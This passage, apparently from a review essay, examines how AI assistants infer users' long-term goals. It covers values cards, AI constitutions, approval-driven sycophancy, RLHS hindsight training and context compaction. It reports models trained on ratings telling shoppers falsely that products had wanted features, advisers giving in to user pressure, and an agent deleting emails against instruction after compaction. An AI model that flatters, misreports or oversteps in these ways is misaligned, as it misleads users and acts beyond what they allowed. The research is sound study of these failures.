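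The shoppers also needed to know enough to choose well from the final list. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the right item among its five recommendations 65 per cent of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56 per cent of the time. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of the examples with ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

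The exact figures depend on a rather artificial way of sorting features, which uses each shopper's purchase history and treats "waterproof" as something people have to see before they know whether they want it. Each shopper also has one correct item, even if they don't know all of its features at first, whereas a person working out what kind of exercise she likes may have no single correct answer to find.

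### Drafts and test runs

A draft can bring out things that questions would not. To ask a useful question, the assistant must already suspect that some feature matters, and the user must have a view about it in the abstract. A draft of next week's plan shows her many features at once, so she can object to one that neither of them had thought to mention. She can also see where her wishes conflict. If the assistant asks about one thing at a time, the office worker may say that she wants three dance classes, two dinners with friends and four early nights. When she sees in a calendar that they don't fit, her changes show what she is willing to give up.

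Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose drafts as one way to handle long, loosely defined projects in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*. They asked 16 professionals at their own institution to write two briefs for the same months-long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. The briefs averaged 175 words for the human and 346 for the AI. Participants gave the human a general direction and a reason to care about the project. For the AI, they added required outputs, approved sources and rules about when to stop and report, because they expected it to follow the instructions literally and continue without checking.

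Participants didn't much like this arrangement. They said they often began without a clear picture of what they wanted, and wished the AI would question their plans before starting work. The long briefs are therefore weak evidence that people can specify such projects in detail, because they show what people do when they don't trust an assistant to fill in the rest. Nobody ran the briefs, so it's also unknown whether the extra words would have helped.

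Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI should show rough drafts, such as an outline or one finished paragraph. It could then do a small test run of the whole project and agree with the user on when to check in, for example at milestones or when it meets an ambiguity. They argue that people find it easier to recognise what they want, or what has gone wrong, in a draft or test run than to list every requirement from memory. They present these ideas as hypotheses and have not tested them.

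For the office worker, a test run might be two weeks of the plan. It would show her things a written draft can't, such as how she feels after a late class and whether she enjoys dancing at all, but not whether her body will feel better in November. Drafts also share a drawback with questions, which is that a person may become attached to the first version she sees. Showing her drafts of two or three quite different weeks would reduce that risk.

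### Answers people make up when asked

Psychologists have found that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes this research and its consequences for training AI on human judgements. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people build an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options in their heads. In 1971 he and Sarah Lichtenstein had described *preference reversals*, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher rating when they score each option separately. Other studies found that the order of the options and the presence of irrelevant alternatives also affect people's choices.

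Suppose the office worker chooses a dance course over a climbing course, but rates climbing eight out of ten and dancing seven. An assistant that asked her only to choose would sign her up for dancing, and one that asked only for ratings would sign her up for climbing. Either assistant could repeat its question, get the same answer, and become more confident.

This is also a problem for the calculation about Saturday, because an answer can be right 80 per cent of the time only if she already has a preference. If she had none until the assistant asked, the question helped to create one. That isn't necessarily bad, since people also make up their minds by talking to friends, but the assistant shouldn't treat the new preference as one she had all along.

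*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* separates three reasons a person's answers may vary, which can look the same in the data. Different considerations may matter more to her in different circumstances, as when she prefers dancing in winter and climbing in summer. She may have no preference at all, which the paper calls a *non-attitude*. Or her answers may depend on the wording or order of the questions. An assistant can learn about her goal only from the first kind of variation.

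An assistant could look for these differences by reversing the order of the options, or by asking for a choice one week and a rating the next. It could also mention the downsides of each option. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions with real participants, gave every answer to a question both a benefit and a downside. It's easy to say yes to "Would you like to dance more?", but "Would you dance on Fridays if it meant seeing your friends less?" makes her consider what she would lose. If her answer changes when the assistant only swaps the order of the options, they will probably both learn more from a trial class than from another question.

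## Can values be written down in a richer form than preferences?

Suppose the office worker always prefers a dance class to an evening at home, however the assistant words the question. The assistant can record this as a *preference ordering*, which ranks some options above others. Then the dance studio closes. The assistant could suggest online lessons, so that she can keep dancing, or a weekly meal with people from the class, so that she can keep seeing them. The ordering doesn't help the assistant choose between these because it doesn't record why she liked the class.

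### What a ranking leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an assistant that doesn't know the reasons for a person's preferences is unlikely to extend them to new options in ways she would endorse. If she ranks a class above an evening at home, that could mean she tends to choose the class, enjoys it more, or thinks it better overall. People construct such rankings from reasons, which usually involve thick concepts such as health or beauty.

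The usual mathematical form also has trouble with acts that get their meaning from the past. A standard reward function scores each moment separately and adds up the scores:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …,

where s is the situation at each step and a is the action. Suppose the office worker promises her sister in March that they will walk a charity route together in June. The walk then matters partly because she promised, but R scores it from the situation in June alone. An engineer could add the promise to the description of that situation, but only after realising that promises matter. A utility function defined over whole histories would have room for the promise from the start. However, so many functions of that kind fit the same behaviour that the assistant couldn't tell which one was hers.

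Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The office worker first judges each option by each of her values separately, such as ease of movement and friendship. Then she works out how much each value matters on this occasion, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts. A model that keeps the first step separate still includes her reasons when the studio closes. For narrow tasks such as buying groceries, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept an ordinary ranking, because people readily trade price against quality.

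### Standards for an assistant's role

They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role, and point out that developers already do something like this. In RLHF, people usually judge how well an answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than saying what they would want for themselves, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard for good answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a general-purpose AI assistant on the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant stays aware that it may be wrong about what a person wants. It helps her understand the options in a hard choice without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also refuses to help her harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected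 to have a say in setting these standards.

A role standard describes how to help, but the assistant still has to learn what each user wants, as they acknowledge. Suppose the office worker asks at ten at night to cancel tomorrow's class. The standard allows the assistant to remind her of what she cares about, but the assistant can do this well only if it knows what that is. If it is wrong about her values, it might pester her to go when she needs the sleep.

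### Can preferences be corrected?

A defender of preferences can reply that nobody should rely on raw choices. An assistant could instead use *laundered* preferences, the ones the office worker would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Welfare economists make a similar correction when they ignore choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that such corrections rely on judgements from outside the preferences, because someone has to decide which information counts and which conditions distort a choice. For example, the office worker might skip one class to scroll through videos for two hours and another to finish a novel. Many people would discard the first choice as compulsive and keep the second, but the data show only that she preferred staying home both times. To tell the choices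 apart, the assistant needs a view about which ways of spending an evening are good for her.

She could supply that view herself by saying which choices she regrets. Her regrets are probably a better source than an economist's list, but a ranking based on them would still be insufficient. She may regret missing a class because she cares about her body or because a colleague made a remark about her weight, and the ranking would record both regrets the same way.

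Outside judgements also affect which comparisons to ask about. Edelman and colleagues note that an interviewer who wants to find out whether someone values integrity must know to ask about cases where telling the truth would be unkind. Corrected preferences can still be useful. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that every method of inferring goals needs some assumptions of this kind, and Edelman and colleagues mainly want people to state those assumptions openly.

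### Thick models of value

Their alternative is a *thick model of value*, which restricts what can count as a value without settling which values people should hold. They compare it with preferences and with *values-as-text*, which are values stated in plain language with no agreed structure.

| Format | Where people use it | What it might record for the office worker | Main weakness, according to Edelman and colleagues |
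|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Reward models, recommender systems | Dance class above evening at home | Values, habits and addictions look the same |
| Values-as-text | AI constitutions, prompts | "Help me get healthy and fit" | The AI must work out afresh what the words require in each case |
| Thick models | A few research projects | What she pays attention to when deciding how to move or rest, and in which situations | Still mostly theoretical |

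They illustrate the weakness of plain text with a student who asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. An AI instructed to "be helpful" could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't connect helpfulness with learning or honesty, so the AI may respond differently to similar requests.

Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure:

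- Limit what a value can be about, for example by excluding things people want only as a means to something else.
- Require a link to practice, so that a social norm counts only if a community really follows it.
- Test whether a value does the work that values do, such as remaining useful from many people's points of view.
- Ask whether a new value improves on an old one, for example by correcting an omission or by showing how to balance two values that conflict.

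The restrictions aren't entirely neutral. Edelman and colleagues exclude "acquiring wealth", for example, though some people would say building a fortune is part of what they live for.

They give the hypothetical example of a user who wants to live healthily. An assistant might find out that she cares more about vitality and joy in physical activity than about her biomarkers. They don't report testing such an assistant.

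### From an interview to a values card

The most developed example comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs one that is open, which is merely instrumental, but she may also look for one where they can talk intimately, which reflects a value.

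Their method begins with an interview by a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 in their trial. People asked about their values tend to answer with slogans or rules, so the chatbot asks what they pay attention to when they make a choice. If they offer a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects. If they get stuck, it asks about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it.

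The chatbot then checks which of these criteria matter to the person in themselves and puts them on a *values card* with a title and a one-line summary. She can ask for changes until she is satisfied. In this format, a card for the office worker might read:

*Moving with ease.* Choose activities that help me feel at home in my body.
- Moments when a movement goes smoothly without my forcing it
- Stiffness that has gone by the end of a session
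- Skills I can feel improving from one month to the next
- Chances to play, without keeping count

If the studio closed, this card would favour the online lessons, while a card about friendship would favour the meals. The chatbot would leave "a studio near my bus stop" off the card because it is only a means. The assistant still needs to know about the bus stop and her bad knee, so the card can't replace the ordinary facts the assistant learns by asking questions.

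### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues combine cards from many people into a *moral graph*. An arrow from one card to another means that participants judged the second value wiser in a particular context. The researchers count the second value as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the first one in that context. The second value may clarify what was important about the first, or balance it with other concerns.

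Suppose one card is about self-discipline and another is about restorative rest. GPT-4 would write a short story about a woman who never skipped a session until she realized that the point of her discipline was to look after herself, and that a night off sometimes did this better. Participants would answer yes, no or not sure when asked whether she had become wiser. If most said yes, the graph would gain an arrow from discipline to rest for the context "when deciding whether to skip a session".

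The card on rest could list "tiredness that an evening off would mend" and "promises to other people that I would break by staying in". Together these help distinguish rest from laziness, which a count of idle hours can't do.

Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, to find the leading value in each context. Each card passes part of its score along its arrows. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, the first judgement also raises D's score, an effect that a simple count of votes would not capture.

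### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

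The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants. After duplicates were merged, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgements of wisdom formed only one small cycle. Most of the 3,570 possible pairs of values had no ranking. About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well.

Participants also saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair. An appendix treats this as evidence that people endorsed the winning value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because a person can think the position is fair and still prefer their own value.

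Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that the values of people with relevant experience would rank highly without anyone choosing experts in advance. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly when ranked by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value, which came up in about 13 conversations.

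The stories are a weaker part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change sound like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally persuasive stories in the opposite direction and seeing how many people accept those too.

The graph was meant to guide a chatbot that talks to everyone, and its majority judgements have no special authority over how the office worker lives. Other people's cards could still give her ideas. The Tempo participant who couldn't say what their own goal was had asked for a few alternatives, and the cards could provide some.

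### Constitutions and other written specifications

AI companies mostly describe the values they want in ordinary prose. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list of principles for its model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good judgement over strict rules and explains the rules it does set. It warns, for instance, that training Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the user. When Anthropic announced the document, it said that explaining its reasons makes good values more likely to develop in training.

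Anthropic describes helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and contrasts this with pleasing them. It also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. These aims could conflict when the office worker asks to cancel tomorrow's class, and Claude would have to judge which matters more.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority and sets default behaviour for cases where nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rejects one familiar proxy but does not specify what benefits a particular user.

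OpenAI argues that more capable models will still need written guidance, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another, and people need a public text to debate. But it doesn't expect explicit rules to cover everything, and it lists tracking a person's intent over time among the skills models will need.

Klingefjord and colleagues criticised earlier constitutions as vague, citing a principle that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities". The newer documents address part of this criticism because they include reasons, priorities and, in OpenAI's case, worked examples. A values card is also text that a language model has to interpret, and "moments when a movement goes smoothly" needs interpretation just as "deep interests" does. But the card has the advantage of being specific to one person and one kind of choice. The two could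 be used together, with a constitution describing how to treat users in general and a card describing what a particular user cares about.

### Weaknesses of values cards

A card is still a simplification, and the person who approves it may not fully agree with it. Klingefjord and colleagues print an interview with a Christian participant whose card said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She said this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only its interactions with her, although the study was meant to find values for a shared system. She replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The card also mentioned feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she hadn't brought up.

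The office worker might likewise approve "Moving with ease" because it sounds like the person she hopes to be. Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about plain text, that an AI can mistake its own suggestions for the user's values once she has accepted them. Asking her about real choices she has made offers some protection, because inventing a history is harder than agreeing with a phrase. Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that this protects against well-meaning participants who repeat slogans, and they leave deliberate manipulation for later work.

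Developers could also turn a card into a proxy. In one training method that Klingefjord and colleagues suggest, people or a language model rate answers by how well they follow the relevant card. A model optimised strongly for these ratings might learn to fill its advice with talk of smooth movement and play, whether or not the exercises suit anyone. Klingefjord and colleagues expect less overoptimisation because each value applies only in its own context, but accept that it could still happen within a context.

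There is little evidence yet about long-term results. Klingefjord and colleagues surveyed people about the process and the graph, and left training a model on it for later. OpenAI's published tests of the Model Spec use a small number of example scenarios to check whether models behave as intended. Neither test can show whether someone's year went better. To find out, researchers would have to give some users an assistant with a values card and others an assistant with only a written paragraph, then compare how the two groups were doing many months later.

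## Can approval today stand in for an outcome years away?

Comparing two assistants by how their users are doing many months later is slow and expensive, but the office worker can rate a suggestion as soon as she reads it. If such ratings reliably predicted how her year would go, developers could train on them instead of waiting for the outcome.

Waiting also doesn't reveal which of the assistant's 365 suggestions helped, or whether she had a good year simply because she slept better. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result is called the *credit-assignment problem*. It gets harder as the delay grows, because results arrive less often and other causes have more time to affect them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for training AI on people's long-term well-being, say that as a result developers usually fall back on whatever feedback is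 plentiful, such as ratings or continued use.

### How many people a late outcome takes

Researchers can separate advice from other causes by giving it to one randomly chosen group and not to another. How many people they need depends on d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, using a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Each group then needs about

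n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people, where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 per cent.

If a warmer tone raises immediate ratings by half a standard deviation, researchers can detect the effect with 63 people per group. They need about 1,570 per group to detect the effect of a piece of advice that improves fitness a year later by a tenth of a standard deviation. For one suggestion among 365, an effect of a hundredth of a standard deviation might be more realistic, and detecting that would take 157,000 people per group.

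Some people also drop out. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a 28-day trial that recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 4,060 people per group for 1,570 to finish. Those who stay may differ from those who leave, because people who find an assistant useless have little reason to keep answering surveys about it.

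A company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough people for a year-long trial. But the trial would test one change to one model, which the company will probably have replaced by the time the results arrive. Training a reward model takes thousands of separate judgements, and each has to come quickly.

### How approval becomes flattery

Anderson and colleagues use *sycophancy* to mean agreement or endorsement that the evidence doesn't justify. They see it as a predictable result of training on approval. This can happen even if raters like flattery only slightly.

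Suppose one answer praises a user's plan and another, equally useful, points out a flaw in it, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the praise. A reward model fitted to their choices scores the praise ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405 points, higher. RLHF usually includes a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the trained model close to the original. In the model that scores best after this penalty, the odds of praise are still the original odds multiplied by e^(0.405/β). If β is 0.1 and the original model gave the two answers equally often, the odds become about 58 to 1, so fewer than 2 per cent of the trained model's answers mention the flaw, although 40 per cent of raters preferred the answer that did.

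Deployed chatbots tend to agree with people. A study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, described in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), found that chatbots giving personal advice often went along with users even when those users described harmful or illegal behaviour. Anderson and colleagues add that OpenAI has had to roll back updates that made its models too flattering. Neither fact proves that ratings are the cause, since a model might learn some of this from its training text, where people are often polite to each other.

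### Rating the advice after seeing what happened

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the cause in *RLHS* (*reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*) by changing what the evaluator knows when she rates advice. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rates advice immediately, so she has to predict how following it would turn out, and she bases much of that prediction on the advice itself. The AI can therefore get a better rating by making her more optimistic, without improving the result.

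RLHS adds a step before the rating. After the user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a language model serving as a *world model* simulates the consequences. The evaluator gives her rating only after seeing them. The rest of the training is unchanged.

Liang and colleagues tried this on assistants that helped people shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. The assistant could see three options, each with a price and eight features, but the user had to ask about the features. Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its *true utility*. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the human evaluator and the world.

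Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings in the shopping task raised simulated satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but lowered true utility to −0.71, a worse result for shoppers than buying nothing. With RLHS, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three had it. Training on immediate ratings produced the false answer that two of them did, while RLHS produced the correct answer that none did. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

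They then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked questions, decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Participants rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
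| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they found out what they had bought, so the first rating was very weak evidence of which assistant had helped more.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the maximum error in an evaluator's judgment shrinks as hindsight covers more days. Suppose each day's delay multiplies the value of a result by γ, a number below 1. An evaluator with N days of accurate hindsight misjudges the difference between two courses of action by at most γ^(N+1) times the largest difference possible. If γ is 0.99, a result a hundred days from now is worth a little over a third of the same result today. The error can then be as high as 73 per cent of the largest possible difference with a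 month of hindsight, but at most 2.5 per cent with a year.

The proof assumes that the evaluator sees what really happens, so it applies to a simulated future only if the simulation is accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model helps, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading her. When they tested this by having the small Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes itself, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

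But whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact settled before the customer chooses. Nobody can simulate the office worker's body after a year of dancing nearly as accurately. If the world model wrongly assumes that running through knee pain strengthens the joint, evaluators will see a healthy knee in every simulation and approve. The assistant can't raise its rating by lying, but it can learn to give advice whose results the simulator overrates, so the simulator becomes another proxy. The participants also had an easier task than she does, because the researchers told them which feature to look for. Liang and colleagues accept that longer processes with many stages will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

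### When the user argues for the easier option

A person's immediate wish can also conflict with her goal while she is still talking to the assistant. Sean Kelley and Christoph Riedl built *GoalPref-Bench* to test what a model does then. In each of its 250 scenarios, someone has a long-term goal and an immediate preference that works against it, such as wanting to train without getting injured but preferring extreme challenges to gradual progress. The AI's job is to help with the goal. It receives facts that the person doesn't know, along with reasons to be honest and reasons to please the person.

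In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) had one copy of the language model Qwen3 235B give advice and another play the user. For ten rounds, the user rejected any advice that required effort and kept asking for a shortcut. After each round, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the adviser still supported the goal or had given in.

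In Kelley and Riedl's statistical model, each round of argument multiplied the odds that the adviser would give in by about 1.4. Giving the adviser a short profile of the user, with details such as age, education and personality, made no clear difference. But when the user built those details into the objections and appealed to personal experience, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with generic objections. That would raise a 10 per cent chance to 34 per cent.

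The user's personal arguments were therefore a bigger problem than the assistant's knowledge about her. But some personal arguments are good. If the office worker says that early sessions leave her too tired to drive safely, the assistant should change the plan. Kelley and Riedl wrote the scenarios so that the preference undermines the goal, but a real assistant would have to work out whether it does.

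Personalisation had the opposite effect in another of their tests, which compared single answers from nine models to personal questions taken from Reddit. The judge picked the personalised answer as more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would mean no difference. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes models more independent when they act as advisers and less so when they act as peers. They class the GoalPref scenarios as peer conversations, which is odd, because the AI in them has an adviser's job. A simpler explanation for the opposite results is that one test used single answers and the other used ten rounds of pressure. Both the users and the judge were language models, and the long arguments involved only Qwen3, so it isn't known how often this happens to real people.

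### Following people for weeks or months

People often think well of AI advice when they judge it right after reading it. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts compared advice from language models with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

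In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after people received such advice. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The team split those discussing a problem across eight conditions, which varied the model's instructions and whether it had the person's details. About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later.

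By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed it.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. If the score has a standard deviation near one, as such scores usually do, the trial rules out anything more than a very small average benefit over talking about hobbies. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

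People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. But this was equally true in the hobby group, and people who were ready to change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Access to personal details raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent and slightly improved later well-being, but only to the level of the hobby group.

The result concerns one conversation with a model released in May 2024. Twenty minutes of advice from anyone would be unlikely to make a measurable difference to general well-being weeks later. The office worker's assistant would have a year. Her goal is also narrower than general well-being, so a scale covering anxiety and job satisfaction could miss that her knee had stopped hurting.

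Few of the longer studies measure whether people reached a goal of their own. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, over a university semester. Users' positive feelings improved relative to the control group's. Loneliness fell in both groups, presumably because students made friends as the semester went on, but it fell more steeply among users. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the app with the whole drop in loneliness.

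In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had neither. People's impressions of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about them, so a rating on the fifth day may partly reflect familiarity. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found, over 28 days of assigned daily conversations, that chatbot use can change whom people prefer to talk to about personal matters. A user's later verdict may therefore rest on preferences the chatbot helped to form.

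### Should developers train on long-term well-being?

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that is trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The ordinary mode would stay the same for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can immediately judge whether the result is good.

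Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, make a similar case and extend it to society as a whole. They argue that an interaction can help someone at the time and still gradually harm their thinking, relationships, emotional life or sense of agency. For instance, using an AI to rehearse a difficult conversation can give a person confidence, but if she hands every conflict over to it, she may lose the skill of handling conflict herself. They acknowledge that training methods are only one cause of such harms.

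Liang and colleagues gave good evidence for part of this case by showing that training on immediate approval can leave people worse off, at least in a simple shop. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues offers less support than Anderson and colleagues suggest when they cite it as a sign that assistants are not serving people well. It found no lasting harm. It also didn't test a model trained on later outcomes, so nobody knows whether such a model would have done better.

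Of the three kinds of training signal that Anderson and colleagues suggest, the least resource-intensive is a score for each reply based on habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would still have to check that these scores predict later outcomes. The most resource-intensive is to wait and compare whole histories, preferring those that end with less regret.

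A *value model*, which predicts the eventual outcome from what has happened so far, falls between these in cost. Suppose it predicts in January that the office worker will rate her year 5 out of 10. It predicts 6 in April and 5.5 in July, and in December she rates the year 7. Developers can reward the assistant for each change, giving it rewards of 1, −0.5 and 1.5. These always add up to her final rating minus the first prediction, here 2. The assistant gets feedback along the way, but it can increase the total only by improving her final rating. If the developers save time by using a prediction in December instead of her rating, the assistant can increase its total by raising that prediction, however her year goes.

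Even with a real rating from the office worker in December, someone has to decide what she should rate. Anderson and colleagues mention established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but a critic can reply that these are proxies too. An assistant that optimised life satisfaction might steer her towards modest aims she is sure to achieve, and talk her out of a charity walk that she would have hated at the time and been proud of for years. Denton and colleagues describe a discouraging precedent in recommender systems. Companies first optimised these for clicks and, when they saw the harm, switched to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether users kept coming back.

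Sometimes it isn't clear whether a change in a score is an improvement. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. The agent's users ended up less committed to their career plans. A commitment score falls whether the agent harmed someone by unsettling a good plan or did her a considerable service by helping her notice that she had never wanted to be a lawyer.

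Anderson and colleagues answer that approval and engagement are already proxies, and that companies optimise them without checking their long-term effects. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the present arrangement is neutral, but it doesn't make a well-being score safe to optimise. Waiting removes one source of error, since by December the office worker no longer has to guess whether the dancing will hurt her knee, but she can still be answering the wrong question.

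The paternalism objection is that developers would decide what is good for people and train assistants to push them towards it. Denton and colleagues point out that standards of well-being differ between cultures, and they don't want one fixed standard to replace what people prefer now. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the mode, get a brief reason for any pushback and overrule it, but they admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

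The charge is much stronger against a general well-being scale than against outcomes the user picked herself. In January, the office worker could choose the questions she wants to answer in December, such as whether her knee hurts, how often she sees her friends and whether she is glad she gave up evenings for classes. If a coach reminded her of those questions when she wanted to cancel a class, it would be holding her to her own standard. She would have to be free to revise the questions, since she may not know in January that she likes dancing.

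Critics also worry that long-term tracking would be noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible, to be used first to evaluate models and later, only if the follow-ups prove valid, to train them. That order is sensible because a measure is more likely to stay informative while nobody is optimising it. A company could ask consenting users after six months whether they were glad they had taken the assistant's advice, and withdraw any version that raised immediate ratings but lowered the share who said yes. It would need about 4,200 answers for each version to have the same 80 per cent chance as before of detecting a fall from 60 to 57 per cent. If it tried dozens of versions and kept the one with the highest share, it would be optimising this measure too, though far less intensively than by training on it.

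## Does an AI agent keep to the goal through a long task?

Even if the office worker has conveyed her goal well, the assistant will have acted on it hundreds of times by December, and it can lose the goal in the process. It may drop details when it shortens its record of what she said. It may also treat a step towards the goal as the goal itself, or start working to raise a score instead.

### Shortened records

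A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. Developers measure the window in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A long job produces more text than the window holds. When the text nears the limit, the software that runs the agent usually has the model summarise its work so far, discards the full record and continues from the summary, a process called *context compaction*.

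In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting her emails although she had told it to ask first. The same set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026). Yue attributed the failure to compaction, the summarizing of earlier context to save space, which she said had removed her instruction (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*).

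*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment prompted by an incident of this kind. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeyed until compaction. The summary left out that instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user then told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured which instructions are lost in compaction. In one test, agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules. They could not copy it, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules and the tenth nearly two, although the agents were prompted to include any constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out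 an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. Yet among the models that compacted regularly, more frequent compaction made little difference to task performance for the two with the largest context windows.

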